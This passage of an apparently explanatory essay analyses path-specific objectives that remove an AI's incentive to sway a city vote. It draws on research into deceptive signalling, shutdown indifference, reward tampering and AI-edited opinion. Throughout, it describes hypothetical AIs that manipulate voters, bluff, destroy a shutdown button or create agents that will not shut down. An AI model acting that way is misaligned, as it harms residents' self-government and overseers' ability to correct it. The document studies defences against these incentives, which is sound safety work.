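Pearl proves that an action's effect through a variable and its effect along all other paths are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models. In these models, each cause contributes a fixed amount per unit, whatever the others do. In other models, the designer has to put the default vote into the equations and recalculate.

The audit also shows why the objective uses the default vote instead of a fixed result. If the designer always set the vote to Roads, slanting would lower the AI's score by 0.5 points. If the vote were always set to Buses, slanting would lower it by 3.5. The default vote is Roads in three moods and Buses in seven, so the average loss is 2.6 points. All three choices remove the gain from swaying the vote, but only the default vote weights the two mandates by their chances of winning without the AI's influence.

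Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote the method as a training procedure. The designer cuts edges from the graph, fills in ordinary behaviour for the variables that have lost a cause, and then trains the agent in the resulting model. They tried it on a game in which one player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller defends or retreats, and a second player sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked and, separately, 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

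Without the cut, the signaller learns to defend every time. The second player takes this as a sign of strength and holds back, so a weak signaller gets 2 points by bluffing instead of 1 point by retreating and being attacked. With the cut, the second player's decision no longer responds to the signal during training. The signaller can then gain only the point for matching its type, so it learns to retreat when weak. Signalling honestly lowers its expected score in the real game from 2.9 to 2.8. Sahbane and colleagues say that the best policies in their games are easy to find without training, so the result is a check that the procedure works as the mathematics predicts.

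### The barging experiment

An agent trained in this way does not ignore the delicate state altogether. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round takes so long that the ice cream melts. A person stands in the way on the short path, which runs beside a river, and the agent can barge them into the water. The payoffs are:

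| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, and the run ends | reward 1, and the run ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, and the run ends |
| Barge | the person falls in the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short way. For the path-specific agent, Farquhar and colleagues treated the person's position as delicate and calculated the score as if the person stayed where they were. If the person is on the path, the short way therefore counts as blocked even after the agent barges them off it. Barging gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way.

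Farquhar and colleagues also ran an epsilon-greedy path-specific agent, which acted at random with a probability of 0.1 at each step. To compare the agents, they calculated what each would have earned if every barge carried a penalty of 11. In a world this simple, a designer could write that penalty into the reward, but they used it only for comparison because the method is meant for cases where nobody can write one.

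| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected path-specific score | Expected reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific, deterministic | takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, epsilon-greedy | adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The deterministic agent gives up nine tenths of the available reward but does best by the designers' standard. Farquhar and colleagues say the low reward is not a mistake, because the reward function leaves out something they care about.

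The epsilon-greedy agent sometimes barges the person by accident. The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that this happened in about 5% of runs. Once the person was in the river, the agent deliberately took the short way and collected 10 points. If it had kept to the long way after each accident, its expected reward with the penalty would have been only about 0.5. The accident increases the agent's reward, but the agent does not learn to repeat it, because the score for barging is still calculated as if the person stays on the path.

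### Obeying the actual vote

The same distinction applies to a vote. The city's AI has nothing to gain from swaying the result, but it still follows whichever mandate wins.

This follows from the definition, because each decision has its own objective and its own default. Once the city has counted the votes, the AI cannot change them. When the AI then decides what to build, the vote is the same under the default action as under any other, so the default vote for that decision is the actual vote.

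Suppose the mood is 5 and the AI sends a slanted briefing by mistake. Roads wins, although Buses would have won after a neutral briefing. The briefing scores 5.5, as if Buses had won. The AI then works on the roads, because its later actions are scored under the Roads mandate.

A designer should use the default vote to score the briefing and the actual vote to score the work that follows. A designer could easily score the whole year with the default vote by mistake, and in mood 5 the AI would then earn points for running buses in a city that had voted for Roads.

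Following the actual vote seems better than following the default vote, though one may object that the AI is then carrying out a mandate its own mistake produced. An AI that followed the default vote would be overruling an official result because of a calculation, which few residents could check, about what they would otherwise have chosen. Farquhar and colleagues say only that adapting to what actually happened is "in many cases" what we want, and a swayed vote is a less comfortable case than most. If the briefing turns out to have been slanted, the city can hold the vote again.

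Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a related case, in which a human may instruct an AI to shut down. They examine causal indifference, a method from 2016 that they classify as a special case of a path-specific objective. The agent picks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)]$$

$H=1$ means the human lets the agent carry on, and $R^N$ is its reward for doing its normal task. $H=0$ means the human tells it to shut down, and $R^S$ penalises the agent if it doesn't comply. Both terms count in full whatever the agent does beforehand, so it gains by being ready for both instructions but not by making either one more likely.

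An older method, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being told to shut down. Before the instruction comes, the agent acts as if it never will, so it may do things that make a later shutdown impossible, such as creating other agents that would not shut down.

The city's AI could make a similar mistake. Suppose that before the vote it can order road materials in bulk, which adds 1 point if Roads wins but subtracts 2 if Buses wins, because the money is spent. If the designer always set the vote to Roads, the order would be worth 1 point and the AI would place it. Under the default vote, the AI weighs both mandates by their probability. The order is then worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −1.1 points, so the AI keeps the money available for buses.

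Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference makes an agent obey shutdown instructions if the penalty is large enough and some policy would let it obey. To show that the agent is also safe, they have to assume that its best policies leave the human able to recognise when to ask for a shutdown, and that shutting down would do no harm on average. The equivalent assumption about the city is that residents can still vote sensibly after reading whatever the AI writes, and the objective gives the AI no reason to make that true.

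### More than one vote

Many collective decisions recur. If the city votes on the mandate every year, this year's briefing can affect next year's vote, and the AI's score for this year's briefing depends on what it will write next year. To settle what the AI will write in later years, the definition takes its later decisions from a policy $\pi$, which Farquhar and colleagues take to be the policy the agent currently expects to follow. Only the current decision is then left open, so the path test applies.

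The designer also has to replace every later vote that the present action could affect. Suppose that some residents remember a slanted briefing for a long time, and that it raises Roads' chance of winning next year from 0.3 to 0.5, even if next year's briefing is neutral. The total scores over two years then depend on how many votes the designer replaces:

| Votes replaced | Neutral briefing this year | Slanted briefing this year |
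|---|---|---|
| This year's only | 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4 | 6.7 + 8 = 14.7 |
| Both | 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4 | 6.7 + 7.2 = 13.9 |

If the designer replaces only this year's vote, the AI slants the briefing to win next year's. Replacing both votes removes that incentive too. This is why the proof cuts the arrows into the delicate state at every future step, not just the next one.

A year later, the designer repeats the calculation from where the city then stands, taking as given the first vote and anything the residents still remember from the first briefing. The designer scores the AI's second briefing using the vote that would follow a neutral second briefing in that city. If Roads won the first vote and residents have grown used to the roadworks, the new default vote reflects that, so it can differ from what residents wanted before they had an AI. How to estimate the default is a separate problem,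 but Farquhar and colleagues set the strict condition that the estimate must not depend on anything the present action affects, because otherwise the incentive to influence the vote returns.

### Leaving the vote alone and keeping it the same

The path-specific objective differs from a penalty on changing the vote, but the two are easy to confuse because both use the default vote as a standard of comparison. They also give the same result in the original example. If the city kept the ordinary score but subtracted 5 points whenever the vote differed from the default vote, slanting the briefing would score 8.7 − 0.5 × 5 = 6.2, and the AI would write the neutral briefing.

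They differ when something other than the AI changes people's minds. Suppose the briefing has gone out and forecasters expect Buses to win. A newspaper then reveals that the bus depot is unsafe, and the residents switch to Roads. The AI could send a reassuring letter that would bring them back to Buses, but sending it would subtract 0.2 points.

With a 5-point penalty for any departure from the forecast, doing nothing would score 10 − 5 = 5 and sending the letter would score 6 − 0.2 = 5.8, so the AI would send the letter and undo a change of mind that the residents had good reason for. The path-specific objective takes sending no letter as the default and counts the vote as Roads whether or not the AI sends one. Doing nothing scores 10 and sending the letter scores 9.8, so the AI doesn't send it.

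The path-specific AI would also send no letter if the news had led residents to switch from Roads to Buses. An AI with the ordinary score would then have given up 0.2 points to send a letter that restored the Roads mandate, which is worth 4 points more than the Buses mandate.

Carey argues that the choice between the two methods depends on what the designer knows. A penalty suits a designer who can say how a variable should behave and wants the AI to defend that behavior, even against other people. Carey's example is a recommender system that should protect its users from content creators who try to draw them into political extremism. If the concern is that the AI itself will manipulate people, Carey recommends the path-specific objective, which leaves users free to discover new interests. A city that holds a vote is closer to the second case, since it has no approved result for the AI to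 defend.

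## Where to cut a collective decision

The city's diagram shows the vote as a single node, with one arrow into it from the briefing. A real vote is a chain of events, and an AI that helps run it may affect several of them. The city decides who can take part, and some of those people turn up. Someone chooses the options on the ballot. Residents read, listen and argue, then fill in their ballots. A counting rule turns the ballots into a result, and officials turn the result into instructions precise enough to score the AI by.

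A designer can cut the graph at any of these places by holding the variable there at its default value, the one it would have had after a neutral briefing. Each choice leaves the AI other ways to gain:

| The only thing held at its default | How the AI can still gain |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | persuading those who vote, changing the options or the count |
| The options | persuading voters, or bringing out one side's supporters |
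| What people hear and say | changing the options, the ballot paper, the turnout or the count |
| The ballots | changing the options or the counting rule |
| The counting rule | changing anything that happens before the count |
| The result | changing how officials read it, or how residents respond to it |
| The mandate as officials read it | changing how residents respond to it |

### Checking the list of routes

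If the designer overlooks a route, the AI keeps an incentive to use it, so it helps to compare this list with others. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024), a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, surveys ways to bias an AI that takes its values from society as a whole. Baum sorts them by standing (who counts as a member of society), measurement (how the system finds out what each member values) and aggregation (how it combines the answers).

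In Baum's scheme, standing matches the first row of the table, aggregation matches the counting rule, and measurement covers the rows in between. Measurement includes loaded questions, limits on the options people can choose from, attempts to change what people value, and the form of the ballot paper. GCRI's summary of the paper shows a ballot from the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria, with a larger circle for "yes" than for "no". The scheme stops once the system has combined people's values, so it has no place for the last two rows, where a city reads the result and lives with it.

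Computer scientists have separately listed ways a dishonest chair could fix an election without changing anyone's preferences. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) describes a chair who adds, deletes or partitions voters or candidates. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) treats deleting voters as a loose model of vote suppression. As an example of partition, suppose five of nine residents vote for Buses and four for Roads, and the city counts by district. If two districts each contain two Roads voters and one Buses voter, and the third contains three Buses voters, Roads wins two of the three districts and so wins the vote. An AI that drew the district boundaries could change the winner even if the designer held every ballot at its default.

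An AI could be involved in many of these steps at once. *Agora* (2026) cites work by McKinney that identifies eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from helping to set the agenda to drafting consensus statements.

### Cutting at the ballots

Suppose the city's AI also drafts the ballot paper, and the designer holds the ballots fixed at what they would have been after a neutral briefing on Roads and Buses. If the AI replaces Buses with Trams, the default ballots for Buses name an option that isn't on the paper, and the counting rule doesn't cover them. If the designer treats them as spoiled, only the Roads ballots are left, and Roads wins in all ten moods. The AI then scores 10, compared with 7.2 for leaving the options alone.

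The designer could instead work out how each resident would rank every option that might appear. The default ballots would then be usable whatever the options were, but the AI could still choose the options. Suppose 40% of residents prefer Roads, 35% prefer Buses with Trams second, and 25% prefer Trams with Buses second. If the only options are Roads and Buses, Buses wins with 60%. If the AI adds Trams and the option with the most first choices wins, Roads wins with 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. To prevent this, the designer would have to hold the options at their default as well as the ballots.

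The problem is worse when an AI writes the options. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes how the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, looks for common ground. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts candidate statements for the group. Other models predict how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick four. The participants then rank those four themselves. If the designer wanted the participants' default ballots, it would be unclear what those ballots should rank, because the statements would not exist without the AI. The designer would first need a default for the drafting, such as statements written by a human mediator.

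### Cutting at the result

Holding the result at its default avoids this difficulty because it blocks every route through the result, including changes to the turnout, the options and the count. All the city's path-specific scores so far use this cut, which works as long as the briefing affects the score only through the result and the cost.

One exception is how officials interpret the mandate. Suppose they consult the briefing to decide what a vote for Buses meant. If the AI describes Buses as including resurfacing the streets that buses use, a Buses mandate is worth 8 points instead of 6. With the result at its default, this raises the expected score from 7.2 to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. The designer can remove the gain by cutting one step later and scoring the briefing under the instructions that officials would have issued after a neutral briefing.

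Residents also affect the score after the vote, since they can tolerate street closures or protest against them. Suppose protests would lower the AI's score by 1 point on average after a neutral briefing. A soothing briefing that plays down the disruption under both mandates would reduce this loss to 0.2 points. It would change no votes, but the extra work would lower the score by 0.5 points. With the mandate at its default, the neutral briefing scores 7.2 − 1 = 6.2 and the soothing one scores 7.2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 6.5. The AI therefore chooses the soothing briefing, and no cut at the result or the mandate would prevent this.

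Some evidence suggests that the process before a decision affects how people take the outcome. Political scientists call a losing side's acceptance of a decision "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to strengthen it in a randomised experiment with 181 people. An AI interviewed people aloud about their lives and their views on work policies such as the minimum wage. An interactive chart then showed how far each interviewee was likely to support a proposal, with recordings of the experiences behind their views. All the participants were shown decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the chart saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust. The participants were paid to answer a survey online and did not have to live with roadworks, so the effect on actual protest could be much smaller.

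A city might well want an AI to help the losing side feel heard, but it would be less happy if the AI lulled residents into ignoring a real harm. Both effects run along the same arrows, from the briefing to residents' opinions and then to protest, so a cut can't remove the AI's gain from one effect without also removing its gain from the other.

If the designer decides to count protest but not the result, the score also depends on strange combinations of opinion and result. In moods 4 to 8, a slanted briefing wins residents over to Roads, but the designer calculates the score as if Buses had won. The model must therefore predict how residents who favour Roads would behave under a Buses mandate. It would probably predict more protest than the city would really see. The AI would still have a reason to influence residents' opinions, because it would gain by making them like whichever option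 would have won by default.

### Every path through people's decisions

The general requirement is that the variables held at their defaults must together intercept every path from the AI, through people's decisions, to the score. Let $A$ be the AI's action and $U$ the score. Let $\mathbf{H}$ be the human opinions and decisions that the AI should not gain by influencing, and $\mathbf{Z}$ the variables that the designer holds at their defaults. Then every directed path

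$$A \to \dots \to H \to \dots \to U, \qquad H \in \mathbf{H},$$

must contain at least one member of $\mathbf{Z}$, which may be $H$ itself.

The cut then breaks every path through $\mathbf{H}$, so by the path test in Farquhar and colleagues' proof, the AI has no instrumental control incentive over anything in $\mathbf{H}$. In the protest example, cutting at the result fails because the path from the briefing through opinions and protest to the score bypasses the result. Cutting at both the mandate and the protest would work.

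The requirement is cautious, since a remaining path does not prove that the AI has an incentive, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes. The serious risk is an arrow missing from the designer's graph, because the cut would then pass the test without protecting anything. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the graph is difficult to draw in real settings, and that the designer has to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when that state is people's beliefs. This favours cutting late in the chain, where the result and the mandate are public.

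However, a late cut can make the score harder to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem that Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005, which shows that experiments alone cannot establish a path-specific effect if the action influences a variable with one route to the score that the designer cuts and another that the designer keeps. Residents' opinions are such a variable if the designer cuts the route through the result but keeps the one through protest. The designer then needs the opinions residents would hold after a neutral briefing to work out the vote, and the opinions they would hold after a slanted one to work out the protest, but no trial can produce both in the same residents at the same time. Cutting the route through protest as well removes this obstacle.

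### Five voters who cannot be treated one at a time

Each voter's ballot is a separate variable, but testing the AI's influence on one ballot at a time can miss its effect on the outcome. In a committee of five, for example, Ana votes for Roads after a neutral briefing, while Ben, Cara, Dev and Eva vote for Buses. A slanted briefing would switch Ben and Cara to Roads. Either switch alone would leave Buses ahead 3–2, but both together would give Roads a 3–2 majority.

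| Whose ballot responds to the slant | Votes for Roads | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | Buses |
| Only Ben's | 2 | Buses |
| Only Cara's | 2 | Buses |
| Ben's and Cara's | 3 | Roads |

With everyone else's ballot at its default, neither Ben's flip nor Cara's changes the outcome, and the AI's effect through each of the five voters is zero. If the designer took the ordinary score and subtracted the AI's gain through each voter separately, slanting would therefore still score 9.5, compared with 6 for the neutral briefing. If the designer instead sets all five ballots to their defaults together, Buses wins and slanting scores 5.5.

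Working backwards from the slanted vote gives a different wrong answer. If Ben and Cara have both flipped and the designer restores only Ben's default ballot, Buses wins, so Ben's flip seems to be worth the 4-point difference between the two mandates. Cara's flip also seems to be worth 4 points, for a total of 8, which is twice what the AI gained through the vote.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a cause acts through several intermediate variables. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) study how heavy drinking raises blood pressure, partly through body mass and partly through an enzyme called GGT. When one intermediate variable can also affect the other, they find eight ways to define the effect along each path, depending on how the other paths are set. Only 24 combinations of these definitions are guaranteed to add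 up to the total effect. Those 24 don't include the combination that measures each path with all the others at their reference values, as in the zero effects above.

Treating the intermediate variables as a block avoids the choice, because the designer then measures only how much of the effect runs through at least one of them. The path-specific objective allows the delicate state to be a set of variables, so the designer should hold all the ballots at their defaults together. This matters even more in a large electorate. Among 100,000 voters, a single ballot almost never decides the result, so testing each voter separately would find no influence in almost every campaign.

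### Deliberation spreads the AI's influence

The five committee members have so far voted without talking to one another. Once they talk, the AI's effect on one of them can reach the rest. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In spillover, one person's exposure affects another person directly, as when Ben forwards the slanted briefing to Cara. In contagion, the exposure changes the first person, and that change affects the second, as when Ben reads the briefing, comes to favour Roads and persuades Cara to favour it too.

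A cut at one person's ballot does not stop contagion, because that person can still persuade others by what they say. Suppose the AI can reach only Ben, who then persuades Cara and Dev to vote for Roads. If the designer holds Ben's ballot at Buses and lets everything else run, Ana, Cara and Dev vote for Roads, and Roads wins by three to two.

Such indirect effects can be larger than the direct ones. On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook showed most of its adult American users a banner that reminded them to vote and named friends who had already voted. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) compared users' voting records with those of a small group who did not get the messages. They estimate that the messages brought about 90,000 people to the polls directly and another 180,000 through close friends. This two-to-one ratio is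 rough, because the direct effect was 0.24 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The experiment measured turnout, not how people voted. But an AI that sent such reminders mainly to Roads supporters could change the result without persuading anyone about transport.

Influence can also build up as messages go back and forth. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model a network in which an AI edits what people write to one another:

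$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,\big[\,m\,x_j(t) + (1-m)\,\nu\,\big]$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at time $t$, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_i$ is how firmly that person sticks to their original opinion. $W_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. The AI's edits keep a share $m$ of the writer's opinion and replace the rest with the AI's position, $\nu$. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in the network.

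To apply the model to the city, let 0 mean full support for Buses and 1 full support for Roads. Suppose all residents start at 0.4 with $\lambda = 0.2$, and the AI edits their messages with $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1$. A single edit changes an opinion of 0.4 to 0.46, which a reader might not notice. But after many rounds, opinions settle at 0.57. This shift is nearly three times the size of one edit, and it moves the average resident from the Buses side to the Roads side.

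An AI may produce such a bias without gaining from it. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models to improve people's posts on contested topics without changing their meaning, all nine shifted the opinions expressed on at least some topics. A cut would not prevent such shifts, but it would remove any reward for causing them on purpose.

An AI can also join the discussion as a member. In an experiment from *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), random pairs of people and AI agents described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds and saw each other's descriptions. When a third of the members were AI agents, the agents contributed 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. People at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, but increasingly adopted them as they came closer to the group's norm. Residents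 might resist for longer when discussing a transport policy, because they have more at stake than in naming a shape, but labelling the AI's contributions may still not stop them spreading once other people have started repeating them.

The graph of a deliberation is hard to draw. Ben and Cara influence each other, but a causal influence diagram cannot contain loops, so the designer has to give each person a separate node for each round of discussion, with arrows running only forward in time. The designer cannot tell from records of a single moment where the arrows go. Bhadra and Schweinberger point out that if Ben and Cara both end up favouring Roads, Ben may have convinced Cara, Cara may have convinced Ben, or something unobserved may have convinced both.

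The designer can avoid part of this work by treating all the residents' opinions, in every round, as one delicate variable. The cut blocks every path through the discussion, regardless of who persuaded whom. The designer still has to estimate what the residents would have thought by default, and the AI gets no credit for improving the discussion.

### Who should decide what to cut

Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate an ethical decision. In the city, it is partly a choice about which kinds of influence on residents the AI may gain from. Someone has to decide whether the AI may gain by calming protests, raising turnout or making the discussion friendlier, and the causal graph does not determine the answer.

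If the pay of the company that runs the AI depends on the score, the company has an interest in classifying protest as robust, which would let the AI earn points by preventing it. This is a reason not to leave the choice of cut to the company, even though it knows the system best. Several of these cuts are defensible, and Baum warns that designers can pick a defensible rule for reasons they could not defend.

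Residents could vote on what to cut, but the AI might sway that vote too. Baum describes a similar circularity in which society's combined values can't determine who has standing, or how to measure and combine their values, because the combined values depend on those answers. Designers therefore have to bring in some outside ethical standard.

This objection is weaker for a city than for someone designing a voting system from scratch. The city already has an electoral roll, a counting rule and a council that residents can remove. Before the AI takes any part in public debate, the city can use these to decide which influences may count towards the AI's objective, and publish the list. An electoral commission could then check the company's causal graph against the list. If residents later want to change the list, the AI should stay out of that vote, or the designer will have to exclude its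 influence on that vote from the objective too.

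## What the real vote is replaced with

So far the default vote has come from the city's equations, in which Roads wins in three moods out of ten after a neutral briefing. A real designer has no such equations and has to estimate how the vote would have gone. As long as the AI's briefing cannot affect the estimate, the AI gains nothing by slanting the briefing, even if the estimate is badly wrong. But the AI also relies on the estimate in everything else it does before the vote, so a bad estimate does damage there.

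Suppose the AI has time before the vote to prepare for one mandate, by lining up either road crews or bus drivers. Preparing for Roads is worth 4 points if Roads wins, preparing for Buses 3 points if Buses wins, and preparing for the losing mandate nothing. If Roads has a default chance $p$ of winning, the AI expects $4p$ points from preparing for Roads and $3(1-p)$ from preparing for Buses. It therefore prepares for Roads whenever $p$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

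### Simulate, forecast or freeze

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The one they consider most principled is to choose a policy that people trust, such as always sending a neutral briefing, and simulate the vote that would follow. This requires a good simulation of the whole system. A designer who can't build one can forecast how opinion would move by itself, for instance by extending the trend in past polls. The simplest option is to keep using the last known result, which works if opinion changes little.

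In the city, the three methods might disagree like this:

| Default vote | Chance of Roads | Value of preparing for Roads | Value of preparing for Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vote after a neutral briefing | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Forecast from past polls | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Last year's result, which was Roads | 1 | 4 | 0 |

None of these defaults rewards slanting. But if 0.3 is the right figure, an AI trained on the forecast or the frozen result prepares for Roads and gains 1.2 points on average, when preparing for Buses would have gained it 2.1. The frozen result distorts the comparison most, because it makes preparing for Buses look worthless in a city where Buses would win seven times in ten.

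A designer can reduce this distortion by freezing opinions instead of the winner. If Roads won last year with 50.5% of the vote, a bell-curve forecast with the earlier standard deviation of 2 percentage points gives Roads a 0.6 chance of winning this year, whereas freezing the winner treats its victory as certain.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three methods in a simulated content recommender. Their trusted policy recommended topics at random, their forecast had each user's preference for their favourite topic grow slightly at every step, and their frozen state was the users' starting preferences. All three methods slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, though the trusted policy did slightly better, and each added less than 15% to the training time. Errors matter more for a vote than for a recommender, because a small error in estimated opinion can change the estimated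 winner.

They add that the default should not depend on the policy the AI is currently learning, because otherwise the standard proofs that training settles on a best policy no longer apply. Some earlier proposals meet this condition, and others deliberately break it.

### Rewards from a world without the AI

Researchers proposed scoring an AI against a hypothetical result before they proposed path-specific objectives. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that have to learn what their reward is while already pursuing it. The paper illustrates its solution with an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been turned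 on.

Their formula works for any default policy $\pi$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

Here $\mu$ is the environment, $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $\rho$ is the process that turns a history into a reward function $R$. The new process, $\eta_\pi$, gives each environment the rewards that would have resulted from following $\pi$. In the city example, $\mu$ is the mood of the electorate, $\pi$ is the policy of sending a neutral briefing, and $R$ is the winning mandate's scoring rule.

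Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment. A weaker property, being unriggable, requires only that the agent cannot change the reward it expects to learn. They use a chess example to show why the weaker property is not enough. A coin flip will decide whether an agent plays White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two rewards. The chance of each reward stays at one half, but after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

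A briefing could similarly make Roads win in moods 8 to 10 instead of moods 1 to 3. The chance of Roads would still be 0.3, but an AI that found roadworks easier in moods 8 to 10 would gain. A designer can remove that gain by holding the vote at its default in each mood, but not by checking only that the overall chance is still 0.3.

In the paper's experiments, a simulated child chooses between becoming a banker, which is worth 10 points, and a doctor, which is worth 1. The correct choice is whatever a parent says, and each step subtracts 0.1 points. When both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary agent asks neither. It remains half convinced that banking is right, becomes a banker and gives itself 4.9 points, although its score by the doctor's standard is −0.1. An agent scored on what its mother would have said becomes a doctor without asking and earns 0.9. Similarly, if the city's AI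 earned the average of the two mandates' scores until the residents voted, it would gain by delaying a vote that Buses was likely to win.

The mother's answer counted as correct only because the researchers had made asking her the default. When the parents disagreed, a different default would have made a different career correct. Similarly, a neutral briefing from the roads department might lead to different default votes than one from the bus company.

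*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses the same idea as "counterfactual reward functions", with a "safe" policy as the default. The agent no longer gains by changing its reward, but it can still gain by learning what the reward would have been under the safe policy. Such learning is often useful, but in extreme cases the agent might forcefully interrogate its user, and the city's AI might badger residents with surveys. The agent may also ignore a real change to its reward if the safe policy would not have led to that change. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem after the vote by scoring each decision afresh, with the actual result as the default.

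Everitt and colleagues suggest something closer to freezing. They would train a separate model of a user's preferences and score a recommender on the clicks this model predicts instead of real clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's preferences. They warn that the model has to predict what the original user would click, without the effect of posts the user has already seen, and suggest training it on how users respond to each post on its own. Similarly, a city that froze opinion at its latest poll would need that poll to predate the AI's briefing, since a later one would already include the briefing's slant.

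### A default taken from the AI's own behaviour

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use the agent's current policy instead of an outside one. The agent draws two actions independently from this policy, carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. If the action it carries out corrupts the supervisor's ratings, the corruption affects the rating of whichever action it asked about, so training does not favour the action that caused the corruption.

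In a version for the city, the AI would draft two briefings, send one and be scored on the other. Suppose it currently slants half of its briefings. Roads then wins with probability 0.55, whether the scored briefing is neutral or slanted. A neutral briefing scores 8.2 on average and a slanted one 7.7, so the AI learns to slant less.

The proof by Uesato and colleagues requires that corruption add the same amount to the rating of every action. The two briefings meet this condition, because a Roads win adds 4 points to both, but the preparations don't, because a Roads win raises the value of preparing for Roads and lowers the value of preparing for Buses. While the AI still slants half the time, preparing for Roads is worth 2.2 points and preparing for Buses is worth 1.35. Preparing for Buses becomes the better choice only when the AI slants less than about a quarter of the time.

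Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, turn this dependence on the AI's own behaviour into a rule. Let $B$ be the channel to ignore, such as the vote, and $C$ the outcome that the AI cares about. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two ways of choosing an action, each of which may involve chance. They define

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(C)\,], \quad A \sim d,\ \ A' \sim d',\ \ B \sim P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(A)),\ \ C \sim P(C \mid \mathrm{do}(A'), \mathrm{do}(B))$$

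An action $A$, drawn from the distribution $d$, determines the channel, and another action $A'$, drawn from $d'$, determines everything else. The distribution $d$ satisfies the rule if no $d'$ would score better while $d$ still determined the channel. The default is therefore the AI's own expected behaviour. The best behaviour in turn depends on the default, so a solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a distribution that is still best when it also serves as the default. Taylor and Olah use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that at least one always exists.

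A game about a shutdown button illustrates the rule. The AI scores one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and scores for shutting down if someone does.

| Action | Button | Score if pressed | Score if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | not pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads humans to press the button | pressed | 0 | 10 |
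| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | not pressed | 0 | 9 |

No single action is a fixed point. If the AI is certain to make 10 paperclips, the button will be pressed, and with the button pressed it would do better to shut down. But if it is certain to shut down at once, the button will not be pressed, and it would do better to make paperclips.

The AI therefore has to randomise between these two actions. If it makes paperclips with probability $q$, the button is pressed with probability $q$. Treating the button as independent of its choice, the AI expects $10q$ points from shutting down and $10(1-q)$ from making paperclips. These are equal at $q = 1/2$, where each is worth 5 points, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. The AI leaves the button alone, as the designer wanted, but its real score is always 0 because it shuts down when nobody has pressed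 the button and makes paperclips when somebody will.

Taylor and Olah also describe a ten-step version in which humans press the button once the AI has made 8 paperclips. The AI scores one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and one point per step spent shut down if somebody does. They propose that the AI make 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, which scores 5 with the chance of a press held at one half. But the AI can see the button, so it would score higher by making 8 paperclips and then checking whether somebody had pressed it. If so, it would shut down for the last two steps and score 2. Otherwise it would make two more paperclips and score 10, for an average of 6. Shutting down at once scores equally well only when the chance of a press rises to 5/9. At the fixed point, the AI therefore follows the checking plan with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down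 at once, even though nobody has pressed the button.

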